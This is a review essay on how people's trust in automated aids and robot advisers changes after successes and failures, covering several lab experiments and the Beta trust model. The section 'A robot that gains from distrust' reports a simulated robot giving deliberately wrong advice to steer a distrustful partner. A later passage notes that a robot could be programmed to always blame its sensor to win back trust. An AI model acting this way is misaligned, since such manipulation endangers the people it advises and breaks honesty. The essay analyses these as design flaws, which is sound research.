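The close match in size between this example and the participants' ratings is partly luck, because the observer's steps shrink as trials accumulate and 20 trials happens to be the middle of the session. The ratio of falls to rises is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the number of trials. It should be about 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 4 for 80%, and 9 for 90%. The participants' ratio of about 3 fits an aid that is right 75% of the time, so it isn't evidence of bias, at least for the three groups taken together. If people in the 90% group also showed a ratio of 3, that would be a bias, because they would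 be underreacting to rare failures.

Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. They could easily have missed one, because each group had only about 25 people and each person in the 90% group saw only four failures. The final ratings suggest that they did. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The 70% aid made eight more errors than the 90% aid. If successes and failures had changed trust by the same amounts in every group, having eight failures in place of successes would have left the 70% group about 45 points below the 90% group, assuming they started level. The actual gap was 25 points. The size of the changes must have depended on how reliable the aid was, how much people already trusted it, or how far the session had gone, as it does for the ideal observer.

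People also differed much more in their reactions to failures than to successes. The standard deviation of the changes was over 4 points for each kind of failure and under 2 for each kind of success. Some of that spread is noise, because a participant in the 90% group had only four failures across three patterns.

### The outcome effect

Yang and colleagues illustrate the outcome effect with two patients whom a clinical decision system wrongly clears of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors find and remove the growths. The other can't afford a colonoscopy and is soon diagnosed with cancer. The system made the same error in both cases, but the man who went without the colonoscopy will probably think worse of the system.

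When the participant's first answer was right and the aid wrongly contradicted it, trust fell by 3.7 points if the participant kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched and got the trial wrong. The difference was significant (p = 0.01) but modest, at 0.36 standard deviations, among the 53 people included in that comparison. Yang and colleagues conclude that people forgive an error to some extent when it does no harm.

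Both trials give an ideal observer the same evidence about the aid, that it made one error, since whether the participant followed the advice is evidence about the participant. The difference therefore looks like a bias, and Yang and colleagues treat it as one. However, people are more likely to give in to an aid when they trust it, and an ideal observer's trust falls after a failure in proportion to how high it was before. Someone whose trust is at 80 should lose a third more than someone at 60, which is almost exactly the difference between 3.7 and 5.0. People may also have given in more often early on, before they had seen many errors, when each new piece of evidence should count for more.

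Yang and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a person's trust changes during the session. The published comparisons don't adjust for trust before the trial or for the trial number. An analysis that did could show how much of the effect remains.

Most of the change in participants' trust tracked whether the aid was right, and the outcome added a smaller amount. Trust fell by 3.7 points when they overruled a wrong recommendation and by 4.2 when the aid confirmed an answer that was already wrong. The aid made no difference to the result in either case, so trust should hardly have moved if participants had rated only help and harm. Lee and See's definition of trust gives participants another defence for weighing the outcome at all. It concerns whether a machine helps a person to reach their goals, and bad advice that nobody follows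 does less damage to those goals.

After correct advice, trust rose by 1.9 points when people accepted the correction and by 1.6 when they refused it, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.29). Yang and colleagues suggest a self-serving bias, in which people who accept a correction are reluctant to give the aid full credit for their success. I find it more plausible that a difference of 0.3 points was too small for the experiment to detect, because the researchers chose their sample size to find large effects.

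### The contrast effect

In the companion example, a doctor and a decision system each assess two women with a painful patch of skin. The system correctly diagnoses cancer in both, while the doctor finds it in only one. Yang and colleagues expected the system to gain more trust from the woman whose cancer the doctor had missed. They call this the contrast effect, in which people judge a machine's performance against a human's on the same problem.

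Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). This is one of the firmer results in the experiment, with an effect size of 0.53. The objection to the outcome effect doesn't apply here, because differences in starting trust should have made this gap smaller. People who accept a correction probably trust the aid more than usual at that moment, and the ideal observer's trust rises less when it starts higher.

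The evidence is weaker for errors. When both the recommendation and the final answer were wrong, the aid lost 5.0 points if the participant had started with the right answer and 4.2 if they had started with the wrong one, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.07).

Whether the contrast effect is a bias depends on what people believe about difficulty. People reasonably treat their own failure as a sign that a picture is hard. If all the pictures were equally hard, the aid's success would count the same whether or not the person had failed. Suppose that a good aid is right in 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and a poor aid in 85% and 55%. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the aid is good by 1.45 (0.80 / 0.55) in a hard case and by 1.16 (0.99 / 0.85) in an easy one. A wrong answer divides those odds by 2.25 in a hard case and by 15 in an easy one. An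 ideal observer with these beliefs would therefore gain more trust in the aid when it succeeded where they had failed, and lose much more when it failed where they had succeeded.

This explains the direction of the contrast effect, but not why participants showed it clearly only for successes. On these figures, it should be far stronger for errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 577 people saw an AI make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams, on either easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use rather than trust, and the researchers set the difficulty without checking whether each participant could have done the task alone. Still, there is less evidence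 than one might expect that people are especially unforgiving of a machine's easy mistakes.

### Feedback and the use of an alarm system

Yang and colleagues gave everyone outcome feedback, so their study can't show what feedback adds. Wiczorek and Meyer varied it in their product-sorting experiment, in which students judged each product by the length of a bar. An aid displayed a red bar for "sort out" or a green one for "pass", and was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. They earned ten points towards a lottery for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one.

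All the students first practised with the aid for 80 trials and received the correct answer after each one. They then worked through another 200 trials, and the experiment compares the half who kept receiving the correct answers with the half who did not.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured how much students used the aid by how far each cue moved their threshold, the length at which they began to call a product faulty. The shifts are in standard deviations of the student's own impression of a bar's length. The joint accuracies in the table are converted from the published sensitivity scores, assuming that misses and false alarms were equally common. The "ideal shift" is a calculation explained below.

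| | 90% aid, feedback | 90% aid, no feedback | 70% aid, feedback | 70% aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Shift after a red cue | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift after a green cue | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ideal shift after either cue | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint accuracy | 89% | 84% | 79% | 79% |

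Feedback made the students use the aid more and feel surer of their decisions. It had no effect on rated trust, although Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that it increased trust. The ratings had probably settled already. After 80 trials that showed the correct answers, an ideal observer would know either aid's reliability to within a standard error of about 3 to 5 percentage points, and 200 more trials would barely change that estimate.

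The researchers had hoped that feedback would reduce overconfidence, but the students' confidence went up. However, the students were rating their confidence in decisions they had made with the aid's help. Those who had the 90% aid and feedback were more accurate, so their higher rating may have been justified.

Students did better with an aid than alone only when they had the 90% aid and received feedback. Even then, they would have done slightly better by obeying it every time. With the 70% aid, they fell a little below their unaided accuracy, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer regard this as misuse and argue that these students should have ignored the aid.

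An ideal observer would not ignore it. The switching rule for fixed levels of confidence would have an 81% accurate person overrule a 70% aid every time. But some bars are obviously long or short and others are borderline, and on a borderline bar the aid's 70% is better than the person's near-guess. If the aid's errors are independent of the person's, the best policy is to move the threshold by

shift = ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

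where r is the aid's reliability and d′ is the person's sensitivity, which is the distance between their average impressions of sound and faulty products. The students' d′ was 1.79. The ideal shift is therefore 2.20 / 1.79, or about 1.2, for the 90% aid and 0.85 / 1.79, or about 0.5, for the 70% aid.

Students who received feedback shifted their thresholds by almost exactly these amounts with both aids, while students without it mostly shifted too little. Someone who used the 70% aid this way and kept their full sensitivity would have been right in about 84% of cases, but the students were right in 79%. Excessive trust probably didn't cause this loss. The students may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, or moved their thresholds inconsistently from trial to trial. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the work as a team effort and feel obliged both to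 contribute and to take some advice.

They also found that students who trusted the aid more after practice later followed its green cues more (a correlation of 0.31) and performed better (0.32). However, these correlations combine the students who used each aid. Students with the better aid trusted it more, followed it more and did better, which could produce both correlations even if trust did not affect anyone's behaviour.

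### A machine that checks the person's own answer

If a person chooses the wrong answer in a task with two options, an aid that is also wrong must agree with them. With more options, the aid can give a different wrong answer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, separated these errors in a study of 35 students doing a mental-rotation task, which tests the ability to picture an object rotated.

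In each of 60 trials, students had 15 seconds to pick which of five pictures showed the same 3D object as a reference image. The AI system then displayed the object it recognised in the chosen picture. The student pressed "I was right" or "I was wrong", saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. The AI was checking the student's work, as a pharmacy scanner might check that a pharmacist has filled a bottle with the right pills.

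The system recognised the chosen picture correctly in 70% of trials and named some other object in 20%. In the remaining 10% it displayed the reference image whatever the student had chosen. If the student had chosen wrongly, the display falsely suggested that the answer was right.

| After a wrong first answer | System named an unrelated object | System falsely reassured |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |
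| Students realised that they were wrong | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to decide | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

False reassurance made students decide faster and get it wrong more often, and it reduced their trust in the system far more. The size of that loss is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report a gap in trust of 8.98 points, but their averages differ by 6.2. Four students never experienced a false reassurance, and the researchers appear, from the statistics, to have analysed the remaining averages as if they came from different people.

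Kim and colleagues interpret the gap as another outcome effect, since false reassurance led to worse final answers. But the false reassurance was itself the worse error. When the system named an unrelated object, it was wrong about the object but right that the student's picture didn't match, which was a useful warning for a student who wanted to check their work. When it displayed the reference image, it gave no warning. An ideal observer who cares about the warning would lower their trust after the false reassurance and might raise it after the other error. Likewise, a robot that reports a rifle in a bag that holds a bomb is wrong about the weapon but right that the bag is dangerous.

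Comparing trials where the machine made the same error but the final answers differed gives a fairer test. According to the online abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, trust fell further in every pattern when the final answer was wrong. The abstract gives no figures, and the students' trust before each trial could again explain part of the difference. The abstract also reports that, in most patterns, wrong recommendations reduced trust more than correct ones raised it.

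### What changes when the decision is about a threat

Participants in these three tasks remembered pictures, sorted bars and rotated shapes for small sums of money. None of the tasks involved judging a threat. The results are good evidence about how people learn from a machine's record when the correct answers are clear, immediate and complete, but any estimate of how strongly people guarding a building would make the same adjustments is an extrapolation.

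The aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues is closer to a threat judgement, but they did not track how trust changed. They suggest that future work measure trust before and after the advice.

For a guard, missing a threat is much worse than raising a false alarm. The two tasks don't reflect this difference, since a wrong "left" is no worse than a wrong "right" in the picture task, and a miss lost the same ten points as a false alarm in the sorting task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several studies in which false alarms harmed trust and performance more than misses did. Most of them used difficult detection tasks, though, and in one study where the errors were easy to spot, the two kinds had similar effects on trust. With a train, a false alarm may only cause a delay, so people who can see both errors clearly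 might mind misses more. An average change in trust "after a failure" therefore can't be applied to a patrol robot without knowing whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm.

Guards also see only some of the correct answers. Suppose the earlier robot, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, works where one warehouse in ten holds an intruder. It is right 90% of the time overall, but only half of its threat reports are right. A guard who searches only after a threat report never checks the "safe" reports, almost all of which are right. Even if the guard counted the outcomes they saw accurately, they would estimate that the robot is right 50% of the time. To correct this estimate, the guard would have to search some of the places that the robot reported as safe.

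## Searching buildings with a robot that recommends protection

A guard who searches only after a threat report never finds out whether the "safe" reports were right. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed a simulated town search that avoids this problem. The person enters every building whatever the advice, so they always learn whether a threat was inside. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, as they do for a real guard. Entering unprotected where there is a gunman reduces the person's health, and taking protection into an empty building uses up time.

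### Forty buildings and an armoured robot

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran the search with 54 students. Each student played a soldier who searches 40 buildings in a row, and completed three such missions. Every building followed the same steps:

1. A drone scans the building and reports the chance that it holds a threat.
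2. A software agent, the adviser, recommends either sending an armoured robot or entering without it.
3. The student chooses. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds and gives full protection. Entering without it takes no extra time but costs 5 points of health if there is a gunman inside.
4. The student enters and sees whether there was a threat.
5. The mission clock stops while the student moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how much they trust the adviser's recommendations.

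The slider screen repeated the drone's reading, the recommendation, the student's choice, the outcome and the time taken, so students didn't have to rate the adviser from memory. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) describe what appear to be the same missions for 24 of these students. They report that 23 of the 40 buildings held threats and that each mission had a 25-minute limit. Sending the armoured robot to every building would have taken ten of those minutes.

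The adviser also had building information that the students never saw. If the drone reported a low chance of a threat and the adviser still recommended protection, a student couldn't tell whether the adviser was relying on that information or was just more cautious.

### Good advice that looks wrong

The right choice depends on the chance of a threat and on how much the person minds injury compared with delay. Bhat and colleagues describe a person's priorities with a weight w on health, between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 − w on time. In their computer simulation of the search, meeting a threat unprotected costs 10 units of health and sending the robot costs 10 units of time. If d is the chance of a threat,

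average cost of entering unprotected = 10 × w × d

cost of sending the robot = 10 × (1 − w)

The robot is therefore worth sending when d is greater than (1 − w) / w. For someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on health, the threshold is a 25% chance of a threat. For someone with a weight of 0.6, it is 67%. At a building with a 50% chance, the first person should send the robot and the second should go straight in, even though they agree about the danger.

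Suppose the person with a weight of 0.8 comes to 100 buildings that each have a 30% chance of a threat. If they always send the robot, they lose 2 units each time, or 200 in total. If they always enter unprotected, they lose 8 units at each of the 30 dangerous buildings, or 240 in total. A good adviser should therefore recommend the robot all 100 times. But 70 of the buildings will have no threat, and the person will have waited there for nothing. If they judge the advice one building at a time, it will look wrong at those 70.

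In the researchers' model of trust, a recommendation succeeds if, given what was actually in the building, following it led to no greater loss than doing the opposite would have. The size of the loss depends on the person's priorities. Suppose the adviser recommends going straight in and there is a gunman. A person with a weight of 0.8 on health loses 8 units from the injury and would have lost 2 by using the robot, so the advice failed. A person with a weight of 0.4 loses 4 and would have lost 6 by using the robot, so the same advice succeeded.

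Bhat and colleagues argue that people generally care more about observed outcomes than expected ones. The outcome effect in the picture-memory experiment somewhat supports this, but the slider screen also reminded students of the drone's reading, so they could have forgiven a precaution that was sensible but proved unnecessary. A direct test would compare their ratings after the adviser recommended protection at two empty buildings, one with a reading of 10% and the other with a reading of 90%.

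### The Beta model of trust

An adviser that takes trust into account needs an estimate of it at every step, and a soldier can't keep stopping to fill in ratings. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that estimates trust mainly from the machine's record. It works in three steps:

1. Give the person two starting counts, α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones. They represent the attitude that the person brings to the task.
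2. After each success, add a success weight to α. After each failure, add a failure weight to β.
3. Predict the person's trust as α / (α + β).

Suppose the counts are 8 and 2, so that trust is 8 / 10, or 0.80. A failure with a weight of 2 raises the second count to 4, and trust falls to 8 / 12, or 0.67. A success with a weight of 1 raises the first count to 9, and trust recovers only to 9 / 13, or 0.69. Trust would return to 0.80 only after eight successes in a row following the failure. The same failure matters less to someone with more experience. If the counts are 80 and 20, it lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.78.

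The model takes its name from the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. The two counts determine the curve's shape, and the ratio is its average. As the counts grow, the curve narrows, which represents a more settled opinion.

If successes and failures have equal weights, the model is the ideal observer that counts right and wrong answers, and its trust settles at the machine's reliability, r. If the weights differ, trust settles at

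r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

If a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 2, trust in a machine that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.67. Guo and Yang fitted the weights for 39 people who had worked with a drone threat detector, and the failure weight was larger for most of them. This is better evidence of a negativity bias than the picture-memory experiment, because a person who only counted successes and failures would weight them equally. But it depends on treating a mark on a trust scale as a probability.

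In the model, a cautious adviser could also end up with little trust. At the buildings with a 30% chance of a threat, an adviser that always recommends using the robot appears right 30% of the time. With weights of 1 and 2, trust in it would settle at about 0.18. An adviser that always recommended going straight in would appear right 70% of the time, and trust in it would settle at about 0.54, although following its advice would leave the person worse off.

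### How well the model predicts, and for whom

Guo and Yang tested the model on each of the 39 people in turn, using the other 38 to estimate a typical person's four numbers (two starting counts and two weights). They then adjusted those numbers to the person's first 10 ratings and to one rating in every 10 after that. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions had a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The error fell to 0.059 when the person gave a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials.

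These are good results, but the comparison leaves out the obvious guess that a person's trust hasn't changed since their last rating. That guess might have done nearly as well, because most people's ratings settled down well before the 100th trial. The researchers also assumed that the machine's reliability never changes.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to an earlier version of the town search, in which 45 people searched 100 houses and the armoured robot took about 10 seconds to deploy. The error rose to 0.127, although the model had more ratings to learn from. This may be partly because success in the town search depends on how each person values health and time, whereas the detector in the drone task was simply right or wrong.

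In both studies, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort people by how badly the model predicted their ratings and by how low their trust was on average. It produced three groups:

- "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that rose and fell with the machine's record, much as the model predicts.
- "Oscillators" changed their ratings sharply from trial to trial, and the model predicted them badly.
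- "Disbelievers" reported low trust almost throughout. In the town search the model predicted their ratings closely, but mainly because the ratings hardly moved.

The first name is generous, because someone who gives failures double weight doesn't update as an ideal observer would. The groups also depend partly on the method, because this kind of algorithm divides people into as many groups as the researchers ask for. One of the two measures used for grouping was the model's error, so "oscillator" means little more than a person whom the model fits badly.

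The same three groups appeared in a larger study, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). The 130 participants had to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector called out "Danger" or "Clear" for each of 100 sites. They could either accept its report or switch screens to check the photographs themselves. After each site, they saw whether the detector had been right. The disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking.

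The researchers wanted to see what happens with a poor machine, so the detector's reliability ranged from 62% to 70%, depending on the group. Its hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (40%) were the same for everyone, and only the base rate of threats changed. Threats were present at 10 of the 100 sites in the 62% group and at 50 in the 70% group. As a result, "Danger" calls were right 18% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second, even though the detector's overall reliability was similar in both.

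Chung and Yang also asked whether personality could predict a person's group. They measured 28 characteristics beforehand, and seven differed between the groups. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted. At the usual 5% level, about one or two of the 28 would differ by chance. Extraversion and high expectations of automation had also differed between the groups in the 2022 town search, so those two differences are the most likely of the seven to be real. A decision tree built on these characteristics put 70% of people in the right group. If about 70% of people were Bayesian decision makers, putting everybody in that group would have been equally accurate. The tree is useful only if it picks out the disbelievers and oscillators, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

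### When the adviser has different priorities

Bhat and Shi wanted to know whether a robot adviser should adopt the priorities of the person it advises. Each student worked with three versions of the robot, one per mission, in varying orders and without being told which was which. One version kept fixed priorities and assumed that the student shared them. Another estimated the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's trust and choices, but based its recommendations on its own priorities. The adaptive version estimated the student's priorities and based its recommendations on them.

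The estimate came from the student's choices, through Bayes' rule. When the drone reports a modest chance of a threat and the adviser recommends going straight in, a high weight on health becomes more likely if the student sends the robot anyway. Refusals are more informative than agreement, because a student who trusts the adviser would probably follow the recommendation whatever their priorities.

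In the first experiment, 30 students worked with advisers whose starting estimate came from people who had done the search before. In the second, 24 students worked with advisers that started by treating every weight as equally likely. The table leaves out the version that learned without adapting, which scored close to the fixed version on most measures in both experiments.

| | Informed start, fixed | Informed start, adaptive | Uninformed start, fixed | Uninformed start, adaptive |
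|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Buildings where the student did as recommended (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Adapting to each student helped only when the adviser started without a good estimate of what students wanted. In that case, it raised average trust by more than half, and students reported less frustration and felt that they had performed better. When the adviser started with a good estimate, students reported a slightly lower intention to rely on the adaptive version, which Bhat and Shi attributed to its being less predictable.

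Students' performance did not differ detectably between versions in either experiment. Performance combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each student had stated before the mission. The researchers suggest that the drone's readings were usually enough for students to decide well on their own. If so, the adaptive version gained trust mainly by recommending what the students would have done anyway. The students weren't necessarily wrong to trust it more for that. By Lee and See's definition of trust, an adviser that ignores how a soldier feels about injury deserves less trust. However, the adaptive version infers priorities from choices. If a student keeps sending the robot because they misread the drone's percentages, the adviser will treat this as a strong preference for safety and keep recommending the robot.

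The 2024 simulation suggests that differences in priorities matter most where threats are common. Bhat and colleagues paired simulated people with simulated advisers, using every combination of weights. Trust ended very low when a cautious person worked with an adviser that favoured speed, and the loss was greater when 70% of buildings held threats than when 30% did. In the safer town, advice to go straight in usually turned out well for everyone. An extremely cautious adviser also lost the trust of an equally cautious person where threats were rare, for the same reason as the adviser at the 30% buildings. The experiments with students can't confirm this pattern, because all 24 searched a town where 57.5% of buildings held threats.

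### A robot that gains from distrust

An adviser that plans around trust must also assume how a distrustful person will act. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans 15 sites and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear. The study had no human participants. In one version, the simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does the opposite.

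Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot's sensors show a probable threat, so the person should wear the gear. The person wears it 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. A robot that plans only for mission success will therefore give the wrong advice on purpose. The person puts on the gear, finds the threat, and concludes that the robot was wrong again. Trust falls further, which makes wrong advice even more effective at the next site.

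Compared with the opposite advice, honest advice changes the chance of the desired action by t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1, where t is the person's trust in the robot. This is negative when trust is below one half. At exactly one half, the person acts at random and the robot has no influence, so the robot gains by moving trust in either direction. Failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, so the robot would sometimes deliberately give bad advice even when trust is slightly above one half.

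With an accurate robot and starting trust of 0.33, the simulated teams lost an average of 768 points in health and time, and trust ended at 0.22. Teams that started with trust of 0.67 lost slightly more, 798 points. The strategy backfires if the robot has misjudged its partner. When distrustful people ignored the robot and decided for themselves, teams lost 809 points with a robot that predicted they would do the opposite of what it recommended, compared with 711 with one that predicted they would ignore it.

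Guo and colleagues first tried adding a reward for gaining trust that was larger at the early sites than at later ones. This stopped most of the deliberate bad advice, except at the last site, where there is no future trust to protect. But when people really did do the opposite of what the robot recommended, teams that started with low trust lost 833 points with the reward and 768 without it. The 2022 town search kept the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite, and added a similar reward.

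The later town searches changed the assumption itself. In their model, people who don't follow the adviser decide for themselves, usually choosing what costs them less on average, with some randomness when the options are close. If q is the chance that the person would choose an action unprompted, then

chance of the action if the adviser recommends it = t + (1 − t) × q

chance of the action if the adviser recommends the opposite = (1 − t) × q

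The difference is t, which is never negative, so the adviser cannot gain influence by recommending the opposite of the action it is planning for.

The students' behaviour supports this change. In the second experiment, their average trust in the fixed adviser was 0.42. If they had done the opposite whenever they didn't follow its advice, their choices would have matched the advice at about 17 of the 40 buildings. They matched at 28, which is what the newer formula gives if students acting on their own chose the recommended option about half the time. The calculation treats a slider mark as the probability of following the advice, but a difference of 11 buildings is large.

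The newer model still leaves the adviser some incentive to give poor advice. Trust still increases the adviser's influence, and the model raises trust only when a recommendation turns out well. An adviser that plans many buildings ahead could therefore recommend going in without protection when a building has a 30% chance of a threat, because that advice will probably look right, even if the person would be better off with protection.

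### Explaining a missed threat

The students in the town search rated their trust on one slider, and nobody told them why a recommendation had gone wrong. The adviser might have missed a threat or accepted the risk to save time. The Beta model treats both as the same failure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested whether people also treat them the same way.

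The 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played a scout following a partner through enemy territory that might contain explosives. The partner carried an explosives sensor and was a human soldier for half the participants and a four-legged robot for the rest. An experimenter in the next room controlled both as on-screen characters. The partner first steered the participant safely around an explosive. After its second instruction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, startling but harmless. The partner then either admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak, or said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time and knew this had exposed the participant to danger. Each participant completed two missions and heard one explanation in each.

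Participants rated three kinds of trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Ability is the partner's skill at the task, benevolence is its concern for the participant's interests, and integrity is whether it follows principles that the participant accepts.

| Explanation | Kind of trustworthiness | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
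| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered participants' ratings of the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, with ability falling most. An explanation that blamed the sensor raised all three ratings, although ability remained well below its starting level. An explanation that blamed the choice of route raised only ability, while integrity did not change and benevolence fell again. Participants also liked the partner less after the second explanation, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

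It is odd that the partner's perceived ability recovered after the first explanation. A partner with a weak sensor will probably miss the next explosive too, whereas one that took a calculated risk may have a perfectly good sensor. An ideal observer who cared only about detection would therefore regain more confidence after the explanation about the route. Participants' comments suggest one reason they didn't. Some blamed the equipment rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot whose sensor is part of its body. The wording may also have contributed, because the first explanation admitted a failure and the second defended a decision. Separating the two causes would require adding an apology to the explanation about the route.

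Kox and colleagues expected people to judge a robot's errors more harshly than a human's and a human's risky choices more harshly than a robot's, but participants rated the two partners similarly. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because each group had 22 people and both partners were game characters. It also had no condition in which the partner said nothing after the explosion, so some of the recovery in perceived ability may have come from walking on without another explosion. That can't account for the gap between the two explanations, since participants kept walking after both.

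For someone following a real robot, the second explanation may be more useful because it reveals that the robot ranks speed above their safety. This matters for every later decision, and rating the robot as less benevolent is a reasonable response. A designer who wanted only to restore trust would have a reason to program the robot to always blame its sensor.

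## When the robot's accuracy or the feedback reverses

If a scout's robot partner misses an explosive because its sensor is weak, it may miss the next one too, but the sensor could also get worse or an engineer could repair it. Guo and Yang's test of the Beta model didn't cover such changes because they assumed that a machine's reliability is constant. When reliability changes, a person has to judge the machine's current reliability from an old record, which can mislead them in several ways.

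A change in reliability is a change in the robot's own accuracy. A patrol robot that was right in 80% of its reports last month may be right in only 50% this month because its camera lens is dirty. A guard who never learns the correct answers gets no direct sign of the drop.

Feedback reverses when the guard sees a run of failures after a run of successes, or the other way round. A dirty lens can cause this, but so can luck. A robot that makes one error in 14 reports is equally reliable whether the error comes first or last, but its record looks different.

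Inverted feedback is false, but the robot's accuracy hasn't changed. For example, a clerk might swap two codes, so that the incident log lists every correct report as a mistake and every mistake as correct. A guard who only reads the log can't tell an 80% reliable robot with an inverted log from a robot that is right 20% of the time with an accurate log.

### An aid that improves and an aid that gets worse

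Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested what happens when an aid's reliability changes in small steps and users aren't told. Their 98 participants, mostly students, decided whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. The cover story was that the colours showed soil acidity.

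On each trial, participants saw the aid's recommendation, then the picture for 1.2 seconds, and then chose a colour. They completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45, changing by 10 percentage points per block. Each block was set at a new imaginary site, and the instructions warned that the aid's accuracy could vary between sites. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

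When the aid got worse, trust started high, rose slightly during the perfect block and then fell after a delay. The Beta model predicts such a delay, because a large count of past successes makes trust slow to change. When the aid improved, trust fell steadily from the first block to the last, even though the aid made no errors in the last 50 trials.

Self-confidence rose in both groups once they started the task, with no detectable difference between them. Trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when self-confidence was higher. This fits the idea that people without feedback judge a machine by comparing its answers with their own.

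In a second experiment, 49 new people started with an aid that was 70% reliable, improved to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, and self-confidence also rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after a very poor start, and that designers should aim for about 70% reliability before people start using an aid.

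I am less sure of that conclusion than of the trust ratings behind it. The researchers compared the new group with the improving group from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign people to the two starting accuracy levels. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the others had trusted the 50% aid, so the poorer start can't have reduced trust straight away. The new group also spent 150 trials with a perfect aid, three times as many as the earlier group.

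### Was missing feedback the reason?

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada, which ran the study, explained the lack of recovery in a post on its website. People who meet a faulty aid soon learn to ignore it and stop checking it. Since the researchers gave no performance feedback, anyone who had stopped checking would not have known that the aid was improving.

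By the formula for agreement, if a person is right 70% of the time without help, every 10-point rise in the aid's reliability raises the rate of agreement by 4 points. That is two trials in a block of 50, which would be hard to notice because chance alone typically moves the count by three or four. Over the whole session, agreement would rise from 25 trials per block to 35, and an attentive person might notice that. But the aid's answer appeared before the picture, so participants had no independent first answer to compare it with.

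However, the group whose aid got worse had no feedback either, and their trust fell as the aid declined. This may be partly because trust fell in both groups. The decline they shared accounted for about 24% of the variation that remained after setting aside other effects, while the difference between their paths accounted for about 4%. Making three hundred near-identical colour judgements could lower people's trust in any aid, and in the group with the worsening aid, this would look as if they were tracking its accuracy well. This can't fully explain the result, since trust rose in the second experiment.

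Rittenberg and colleagues also found that accuracy in the first experiment rose and fell with the aid's reliability, and they infer that people relied on it at least some of the time. I agree, but the result doesn't show that people adjusted how much they relied on it. Someone who follows the aid on 60% of trials, whatever its quality, and is right on 70% of the others will be right on 58% of all trials with an aid that is 50% accurate and on 88% with a perfect one.

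### The same task with the correct answers

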